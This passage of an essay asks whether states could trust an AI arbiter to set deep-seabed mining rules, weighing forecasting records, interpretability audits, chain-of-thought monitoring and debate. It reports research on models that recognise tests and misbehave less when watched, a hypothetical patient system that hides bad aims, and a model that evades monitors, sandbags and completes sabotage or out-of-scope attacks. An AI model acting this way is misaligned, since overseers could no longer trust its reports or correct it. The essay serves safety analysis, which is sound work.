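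Her explanation is that some agents do well in the first rounds by luck, others adopt their opinions, and the errors spread. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, the agents are too similar to tell apart. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and an agent believes 72%. The agent's squared error is then, on average, only 0.0004 a toss higher than that of a prediction of 70%, far less than the ordinary variation between heads and tails.

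Huang then made the agents wait until the 51st round before listening to anyone, which greatly improved their accuracy. At first, the most trusted agents were as likely to be accurate as in the version without testimony, but this advantage weakened once opinions converged. Having half the agents choose their informants at random helped less, because they sometimes listened to agents who were plainly doing badly. The 50-round wait is specific to this model, and Huang points out that scientists often can't wait, since experiments are expensive and some questions offer few predictions to score.

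A similar model by Bruner and Holman gave much better results. Its agents learned slowly whom to consult, and in the end the reliable ones studied the world while the rest listened to them. Huang attributes the difference partly to this slow learning and concludes that the value of public records depends on how fast people act on them. The danger for the states would be to adopt an AI adviser after a few brilliant successes, and then to let rival systems learn from its answers until there are no independent opinions to compare it with.

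### What AI forecasters have achieved

AI systems now have substantial public records in forecasting, where nobody can look up the answers in advance. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported ForecastBench scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark, as the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

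Other competitions support the same conclusion. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly pits a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by about 20 points a question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was down to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In September 2026, an AI system won the separate Metaculus Cup for the first time.

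The parity claim on ForecastBench has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares today's systems with an extrapolation from those results. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, with little of the discussion and updating they normally rely on. It also questions whether the systems are forecasting at all, because half the benchmark's questions come from prediction platforms and the prompts include the current price or crowd estimate. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

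*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compared 527 entries with the price they had started from. It found 442 significantly worse than the price, and none significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system, which led the leaderboard, and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price does not prove copying.

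This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on such a record in the seabed case. A good score may show that a system is skilled at using other people's knowledge, but there is no market where well-informed traders bet on how the seabed should be divided. The baseline models did poorly without a market price, but they lack the best systems' research tools, so the best systems might do better without one.

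Developers can build a record faster by asking a system about past events while trying to hide the outcomes from it. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that such tests are error-prone because information about the outcome often leaks in. Claims of superhuman forecasting based on these tests deserve less weight than results from live tournaments.

The live results still justify a good deal of trust. Someone who wants to know whether a bill will pass by June can reasonably trust the best AI systems about as much as the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes the systems' success mainly to speed and breadth. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and one read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. He still considers its judgement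 generally worse than a person's, but now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he once did. If he is right, these records are better evidence of thorough research than of the judgement the states need.

### From short questions to long ones

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask about the near future. Metaculus scored the bots in its spring 2026 tournament on 297 questions that resolved between January and May. The effects of a mining rule might take decades to appear, and some may never be detected, because nobody will know which species were there before mining began.

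Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several kinds of question on which AI forecasters have not yet proven reliable. One kind is the conditional question, about what will happen if someone takes a certain action. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Causal questions are harder still. If mining towns under a strict quota are poor, the quota may have made them poor, or governments may have imposed strict quotas where mining was already failing. The states' question is causal, because they want to know what their choice of formula would change.

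The institute is studying this in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the results. Real history can't be rerun this way, but skill at predicting a game may not extend to predicting an ocean.

Forecasters with good records can also do badly on particular subjects. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, perhaps because they usually start from how often similar things have happened before. Some forecasters see no special problem, since errors on related questions tend to occur together and these may amount to one mistake. But the same difficulty could arise with industrial mining of the deep seabed, which also has no history from which to calculate a starting rate.

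There is some evidence that forecasting skill extends to longer periods. In a 2015 study described by Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. This is encouraging, but it covers only human forecasters and periods of months. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows how little a short record may reveal about whose long-term forecasts to trust. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to debate long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It later scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall, so the scores give no reason to prefer either group's view of the longer term.

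Researchers who train AI systems study a related problem called easy-to-hard generalisation: whether a model that learns from easy problems can then solve hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, however, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by how often thousands of models got them right, and found that training at one level of difficulty often gave limited benefits at others. Both teams could measure this because they had the answers to the hard questions. The states would have no such answers to check against, so they would have to assume that a system's skill carries over.

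### Choices that nobody can score

Even with perfect forecasts, the states would still have a choice to make. Suppose one formula would bring poor countries an extra billion dollars a year and another would save 200 species. To score the arbiter's choice between them, the states would have to agree on how much money a species is worth, and that agreement would largely settle the choice without the arbiter.

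Forecasters who mostly agree can get very different results when they act on their forecasts, even if they share a goal. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading AI models predict all 104 matches and place a virtual $100 bet on each. They chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Some of that spread is surely luck, since a few unlikely wins can transform the return on 104 bets. Still, a person who knew only how often each model picked the winner would have had little idea which one to trust with money. The seabed case is harder because the parties don't agree on what counts as winning.

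### A system that can recognise a test

A track record is a good guide to a system's later behaviour only if the system behaves the same way when the stakes are real. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each at random, the best model tested would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for chance.

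This ability can affect behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They reported causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being evaluated. This would lead evaluators to underestimate how often the models misbehave elsewhere, even if the models had no long-term plan.

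The 3/n bound does not rule out a system that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. Even three million clean tests of such a system would establish only that it behaves well in tests. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, or score the system on its everyday decisions. Real decisions are better evidence, because a system with bad aims would have to pass up real gains to keep its record clean. But a patient system might do so if it expected a larger gain later. The states could hardly disguise a permanent division of the seabed as a routine case, so the system would recognize that opportunity when it came. Evaluators would have to examine the system's internal workings to distinguish patience from good aims, and even that might not be enough.

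An arbiter might also change the measures, most simply by choosing the questions. Huang mentions that a top scientist who takes on only very hard problems may have a worse record than a lesser one, and an arbiter could exploit the same effect by volunteering for easy cases. Its forecasts could also be self-fulfilling. If it predicts a nickel shortage and traders believe it, they may hoard nickel and cause the shortage. Once it sets the mining rules, it could bring about many of the outcomes it predicted, including some that different rules would have avoided.

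A score can change even when no one tampers with it. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published ForecastBench score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and the results had not changed, because the benchmark's scale depends on the whole pool of questions. An outsider could work out the reason from the public data. If states relied on an arbiter to explain its own scoring system, they might miss a change that favoured the arbiter.

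### A record on many smaller judgements

Defenders of track records can reply that thousands of smaller, checkable judgements give the states evidence of whether the system judges well, so nobody needs to score the seabed ruling itself. People choose surgeons and judges in much this way. The philosopher Joseph Raz assesses authority by whether people do better following a directive than following their own judgement, and many small cases could let the states compare the two directly.

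A system that could not predict next year's fish catches should not manage an ocean, and a long track record would expose it. The states could also break the seabed question into parts, asking the system to predict what the next survey will find at a site where a company tested its machines, how much a new tax will raise, or which governments will break a quota. If the formula depended on 20 such judgements, and the system had an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it would get all 20 right about 82% of the time.

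How far the record applies beyond these parts depends on why the system did well. Suppose the states consider two explanations equally likely. The system may have good judgement in general, which would give it a 90% chance of being right about the seabed. Or it may be good only at questions with quick answers, which would give it a 50% chance. The states should therefore put the chance of a right ruling at 70%. Another million successes on small questions would not change this estimate, because both explanations predict the same excellent results on those questions.

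Ten well-chosen harder questions could separate the two explanations better than the million easy ones. Suppose a system with general judgement would get 90% of some moderately hard questions right, and a system with the narrower skill only 60%. If this system answers nine out of ten correctly, general judgement becomes almost ten times as likely an explanation as the narrower skill, and the chance of a right ruling on the seabed rises to about 86%.

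The states would therefore learn most from questions that resemble the real one as closely as possible but that they can still score. They should ask for forecasts over five and ten years as well as over months, and for the effects of policies that some countries adopt and similar countries do not. They should watch how quickly the system's accuracy falls as the questions become longer-term and less familiar. A steep fall would give them reason to distrust the system on the seabed, even if its overall average is excellent. If accuracy barely falls, they have some reason to trust the system a little further, provided it was not treating the questions as a test.

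The delegates could also let the system set the rules for one mining region for ten years and leave a similar region under rules that humans wrote. This would give them real decisions to score and a baseline for comparison. It would also delay a permanent settlement, and even with figures for income, sediment and surviving species in both regions, the delegates might still disagree about which had done better.

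## Reading the arbiter's reasoning

Researchers can't tell from even a flawless record whether a system has good aims or only behaves well until a decision is worth cheating on. They might be able to tell by looking at how the system reaches its answers. In the seabed case, they could try to find out how the system produced its formula, whether the reasons it gave the states were its actual reasons, and whether those reasons are good.

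Observers could follow an arbiter's reasoning and confirm that it is sincere without learning whether it is sound. They could follow every step by which an astrologer draws up a horoscope, and confirm that she believes in her method and hides nothing, but this would not make the horoscope any more accurate. Conversely, a reader can see that a proof is valid without knowing how the mathematician found it, even if the mathematician lies about that.

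### Explanation or justification

Most guidelines on AI call for transparency, which lets people find out how a system reached its decision. Some philosophers argue that the guidelines should call for justifiability instead, which means helping people understand why the decision is correct. Knowing how a system reached a decision may not show whether the decision is correct, because AI systems usually rely on proxies, measurable things that tend to accompany what matters. One health-care algorithm used patients' expected medical costs as a proxy for how much care they needed. Researchers could see how it calculated the costs, but they could not learn from this whether need was the right criterion, or that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same expected costs.

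Suppose chemotherapy could give a man with late-stage cancer a few more years but would stop him enjoying food, and he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. His doctor overlooks this and favours chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which correlates with preferences like his. If the doctor learns only that ethnicity played a part, she may reject good advice. If a second AI system writes out the argument about food, she can see what she missed, even though the first system never reasoned that way.

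Defenders of justifiability also argue that even a very reliable system needs arguments for its answers, because it is sometimes wrong and a good argument against an answer can reveal when. They add that any defense of a false conclusion must contain a mistake of fact or logic, which an expert reader has some chance of catching.

This is convincing for the doctor, who understands the point about food as soon as someone raises it. The delegates are worse off because they can't follow the real case for the formula. Any argument simple enough for them might omit whatever decides the matter, and the persuasion experiments suggest they would be poor at catching mistakes in it.

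A justification would also fail to expose favouritism. If the formula gave the best sites to the country where the system's makers are based, the system could probably offer a respectable ecological reason for each site. Auditors can catch a bank that hides favouritism this way by comparing its reasons across thousands of loans and finding that it demands a higher credit score from one group. The states will have only one ruling, so they can't make that comparison. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that seems right here. A good justification would be more useful to the states than an account of how the system works, but they can't tell whether a justification is good. They have a better chance of finding out what the system was trying to do.

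### Reading a model's activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. After the last layer, the model turns these numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next token. Researchers with access to the model can record all the activations but must then work out what they mean.

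Much of this research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call such a direction a feature, and have found features for concepts as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge and as abstract as being tested. A circuit is a group of features that affect one another from layer to layer, as when "France" and "capital" together produce "Paris". To check a supposed feature or circuit, researchers alter it and see whether the model's output changes as they predicted.

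Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to translate activations into words, which they call the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer, h, would alter the activations at the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later tokens:

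J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

They read an activation by multiplying it by J and applying the model's own final step. This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging separates what the model tends to produce in general from what it happens to produce in one context.

In one demonstration, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

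A word in the lens could still be a by-product that plays no part in the reasoning. To test this, the researchers told the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. In one trial, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. The researchers swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, changed nothing else, and the model answered "rugby". Over many such trials, the substituted word was among the model's top five candidate answers 88% of the time.

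They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder with equal force. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that when researchers blocked these readable representations, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

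This is good evidence that researchers can read some of the reasoning a model doesn't write out. But the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the part it can read accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. The lens also describes everything in tokens from the model's vocabulary. Extensions can handle longer words and phrases, but a concept that no human language has a phrase for would presumably appear as a jumble of loosely related words, or not at all.

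Rost notes that such methods now work on full-sized commercial models but extract individual features and do not explain decisions. Suppose the lens showed "sponge", "income" and "fair" while the system worked on the seabed formula. The states would learn that the system had considered all three, but not why it gave the sponges a third of the seabed.

### Searching for a planted aim

Inspection can do more to uncover a system's goals. Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One tailored its answers to known biases in the automated graders used in training, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

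During safety tests, the lens also sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could reveal malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. Evaluators could use the same method to remove a system's awareness of a test and see how its behaviour changes.

In both planted cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Someone who already knows that a model writes malicious code will find the word "trick" more significant than someone who sees it among hundreds of other words. A blind audit is a fairer test. One group trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other teams try to discover it. When Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025 with a model trained to please flawed graders, three of the four teams found the aim. The fourth was the only one without access to the model's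 internal numbers and training data, so states that want a serious audit should insist on access to both.

Three out of four is encouraging, but a planted aim is probably easier to find than one that a system acquires by accident. A planted aim leaves traces in the training data, and the teams know that there is something to find. Auditors of the seabed system would not know whether it had a hidden aim, so if they found none, they could not be sure that none existed. A system far more capable than its auditors might also be better at hiding its aims than any model they had practised on.

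### The written chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is much easier to read than activations. A second AI system, called a monitor, can scan it for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that developers could easily lose the opportunity through decisions they make for other reasons.

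A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes the results of an April 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers added hints to exam questions to test this. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hint.

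Failing to mention a hint is a crude measure of unfaithfulness, though. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the original test were faithful by other measures. The 25% is therefore not the share of honest explanations, but it does mean that someone reading the chain to find out what influenced the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

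Reading more of the reasoning can even make a monitor worse. The UK's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check simulated records in which GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses or shared the other model's blind spots, since the two belong to the same family. In other experiments, monitors that read the chain of thought caught problems they had missed when they saw only actions.

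The written reasoning can also help distinguish a misunderstanding from deliberate misconduct. In simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra described in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the institute found that the model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Its reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits of the task before going beyond them. Its actions alone would not have shown whether it had misread its instructions. Clearer instructions substantially reduced the behaviour, so misreading may still have played some part.

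### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

In March 2026, the outlook for reading an arbiter's reasoning was fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models could rarely alter their written reasoning on request, and a model that can't control its written reasoning will have difficulty hiding anything in it.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. OpenAI tested it on more than 13,000 tasks with such instructions. According to Financial Express, when the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra acted without writing any reasoning.

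OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, stated that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

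Most of these results come from tests in which researchers told Astra to hide, so they don't show that it deceives people of its own accord. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model is better at avoiding detection, and OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

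OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for the causes by tracking how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better initial training and some design changes made models better at solving problems without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI expects that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Both measures are imperfect, and the Russian business publication Инк points out that in some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

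Commercial pressure may push in the same direction. A smaller model that writes a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, which lets a model do more work internally before it writes each word. They were less worried about Astra than about competitors taking the idea further, until nobody could read any of the steps.

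The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model for written reasoning that carries more information about its answer. This improved monitoring in all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, because that could teach the model to fool the monitor. These were test models, and a company would still have to choose to use the method on its best system.

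If the system's advantage on the seabed formula lies in steps no human could follow, the written chain also has the weakness that it either leaves those steps out or contains them in a form the delegates can't understand. A monitor could still search the text for an intention to favour someone, but that search would not show the delegates whether an argument they can't follow is a good one.

### Teaching superhuman ideas

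This would matter less if people could learn the ideas they lack. Chess is a good test, since programs have played better than any human for decades. AlphaZero, built by Google DeepMind, became one of the strongest by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could still be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

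They began with positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. They then searched its activations for a direction, v, that was consistently stronger along the preferred line. If z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the rejected one, they looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The requirement of a small v keeps irrelevant information out of it. Each such direction is a candidate concept, though many candidates were already familiar to humans or applied to only one position.

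The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts twice. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and kept the concept only if that version improved on positions it had not seen, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they checked whether positions from AlphaZero's own games could account for each concept better than positions from human games, and discarded 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

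The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. Before studying the solutions, the four together solved 13 of 52 puzzles, and afterwards they solved 24 of 51. The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

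One of the concepts shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without the seemingly pointless detour, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster called another move based on this concept useful but "not natural".

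The study shows that people at the top of a field can learn something from a system that has surpassed them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that, with only four pupils, it is a proof of concept. The puzzles in the two rounds may have differed in difficulty, and the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The experiment with the artificial pupil controlled for general improvement by also teaching it from random positions, but the experiment with the grandmasters had no such control. The filters also limit the conclusions, because the researchers tested humans only on ideas that a weaker program had already learned.

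Other evidence suggests that the remaining ideas may be harder. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different grandmaster-level program. They could identify human concepts in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. Those layers may use concepts that people could learn with effort, or they may combine thousands of small considerations that can't be condensed into a lesson.

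### Ideas with no winning move

The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's. This is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero wins, and a player who doubts an idea can try it in a game. But if the seabed system showed delegates a hundred disputes over shared resources and its rulings on them, until they could predict its rulings on new disputes, their scores would improve whether the system was wise or had trained them to share its prejudices.

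Learning a moral idea can still give people some evidence of its worth. The term "sexual harassment" dates only from the 1970s. Many women who heard it recognised an experience they had been unable to describe, and the concept explained why the behaviour was wrong even though others dismissed it as flirting. They could see that the concept was an improvement without an outcome, such as a won game, to confirm it. Delegates who learned a new idea about fairness could likewise ask whether it made sense of cases that had puzzled them, and whether they still accepted it after hearing the best objections.

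This test works best for ideas that connect with judgements people already make. A teacher who chooses the cases can bias it, since almost any principle looks good on examples picked to suit it. To prevent this, the delegates could choose their own cases and invite critics who had not taken the lessons. If they came to understand the whole argument for the formula this way, they would no longer have to trust the system about it. The seabed case is harder because some of the argument is assumed to remain beyond them.

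### What researchers could tell the states

Inspection would then be most useful for detecting deception and bad aims. If researchers found that the system represented its makers' profits whenever it divided up a mining site, and that suppressing this representation changed the division, the states would have a strong reason to reject the formula, even if they didn't understand the rest of the argument.

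An audit that found nothing would be weaker evidence than one that found a hidden bad aim. Suppose the states think there is a 20% chance that the system has such an aim, and an audit would detect it 75% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls to about 6%. If the system hides its aim well enough to cut the detection rate to 25%, the chance falls only to about 16%. Blind audits of weaker models give some idea of the detection rate, but nobody can measure it directly for a system that is more capable than every auditor.

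Inspection can also expose some kinds of incompetence. Researchers might find that the system forecasts nickel prices by copying the market, or that it relies on a recovery rate for sponges that biologists know to be wrong. Humans could recognise these mistakes once they saw them. But suppose the system gives extra weight to landlocked countries for a reason that no delegate can grasp. If researchers established that this reason produced the formula and that no hidden motive was involved, the states would know that the system was sincere, but they would still need other evidence that it was right.

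## Debate before a weaker judge

People can often see a mistake in a long argument once someone points it out, even if they could never have found it themselves. Debate tries to use this by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who decides between them. The states could have a second system of equal ability look for a flaw in the seabed formula, and would then have to assess only the flaw it claimed to have found. If this works, they could learn whether the formula is right, which they can't learn by auditing the first system's motives.

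### One wrong number among 1,024

Suppose the formula depends on expected payments from 1,024 mining sites. System A claims they add up to $7.3 billion, and system B says the total is wrong. The judge has time for only a few short additions.

A must first state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to $7.3 billion. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and B names it. A then splits that half in two and states a subtotal for each part, and B again names a wrong one. After ten halvings, a single site remains, and the judge looks up the real figure for it and compares it with A's.

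If A's total is wrong and B chooses correctly each time, A's last figure is false and A loses. If the total is right and A answers honestly, every subtotal is right, so B loses whichever halves it picks. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number. A million sites would take only twenty halvings.

The judge doesn't have to search A's figures for a false one because B does. If A had listed all its figures, with a single false one among them, and the judge had checked one at random, she would have had about one chance in a thousand of finding the false one.

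The same method works on some long arguments. A states what it has established by the halfway point, and B says whether the mistake comes before or after. If the case for the formula had a billion simple steps, 30 halvings would reduce it to one. Debate could therefore help when reasoning is too long for humans to follow, but not if the last remaining step used a concept that no human can grasp.

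### What perfect debaters could settle

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and showed that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly decide any question in the complexity class PSPACE.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually treat such methods as feasible and call the class of questions they can answer P. The class NP contains the questions for which a feasible method can check a proof that the answer is yes. For example, finding a timetable that satisfies a thousand conditions may be very hard, but checking a finished one is easy. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. It includes all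 of P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger, though nobody has proved this.

The board game Hex shows how a judge could decide such questions. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a large board, it can be extremely hard to tell whether White can force a win from a given position, because the answer depends on every possible reply to every possible move. But if A claims that White can, A can play White against B. If the claim is true and A plays perfectly, White wins, and the judge only has to look at the finished board to see the result.

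Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the general condition like this:

∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ ∀c₄ … v(x, y, c₁, …, c₂ₙ) = true

Here x is the question, y is A's answer, and v is the judge's final check. The odd-numbered c's are A's arguments and the even-numbered ones are B's. ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula means that A has a first argument such that, whatever B replies, A has a further argument, and so on until the judge finds in A's favour. A can always win exactly when its answer is right.

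The result depends on several assumptions. Both debaters must find the best possible argument at every turn, which for the hardest questions in PSPACE is probably beyond any computer anyone could build. The judge must make the final check without error. The question must have a right answer, and the debaters must be able to reduce it to something the judge can check. The debaters must also be opponents, because two systems that colluded could agree in advance who would win.

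Lechner and colleagues doubt that the first assumption describes the right kind of advantage. They expect an AI system to surpass people mainly by having learned more about the world, and think it unlikely that any system will solve the hardest PSPACE problems. They also point out that a winning strategy can exist without any system learning it. In their model, the debaters do not know what will convince the judge and must infer it from her verdicts. For some problems of this kind, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

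The judge's mistakes can also cause many more mistakes by the debaters. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems in which the debaters make at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but may make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k if she gives k wrong verdicts. The debaters' long-run error rate may stay well above the judge's, whereas in ordinary learning from labelled examples, the learner's error rate eventually falls to the rate of errors in the labels. A system that learned to argue before occasionally careless judges could therefore be much less reliable than they are.

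### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the dispute over the 1,024 payments, B could work out each subtotal for itself. In other disputes, a debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where.

Suppose A claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. B knows that A is wrong, because quick tests can reveal whether a number has factors without revealing what they are. A argues that no number from 2 up to the square root divides it, and splits this range into halves. B has to guess which half contains a factor, and would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach it. After one wrong guess, everything A says is true, and A wins.

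Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In this example, B could show the judge the quick test, but an expert's reasons for rejecting an argument are often harder to show. The judge also cannot rule against every argument that is too long to check in full, because a sound argument might be just as long, and B would be unable to find a flaw in that one too.

Two repairs followed, both by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving, Georgios Piliouras and others. Doubly-efficient debate covers reasoning that an honest debater could carry out itself. The debaters dispute the result of a written procedure with many steps, some of which call for a human judgement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. Debater A claims that the procedure gives the answer "yes" at least two-thirds of the time.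 At each step, A states how likely a particular result is. The two debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither can rig it, and use it to pick the result with the probability A stated. Debater B may stop at any step and object that the probability is wrong. The judge then samples that step repeatedly and rules against A if A's probability is too far off.

The method is doubly efficient because honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge examines at most one step. The number of samples she needs is

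r = 192d² ln 100, where d is about 150K

and K measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final result. This number does not depend on how long the procedure is. But even when K is 1, it comes to about 20 million samples, which for a disputed human judgement means asking people the same question 20 million times. The constants serve to make a proof work and are not an estimate of what a real debate would need. Still, nobody should read the theorem as a plan for a conference of delegates.

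Doubly-efficient debate does not help B with the 600-digit number, because B has no feasible way to search for the factor. The prover-estimator protocol is meant for such cases. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick an estimate and show that it is too high or too low.

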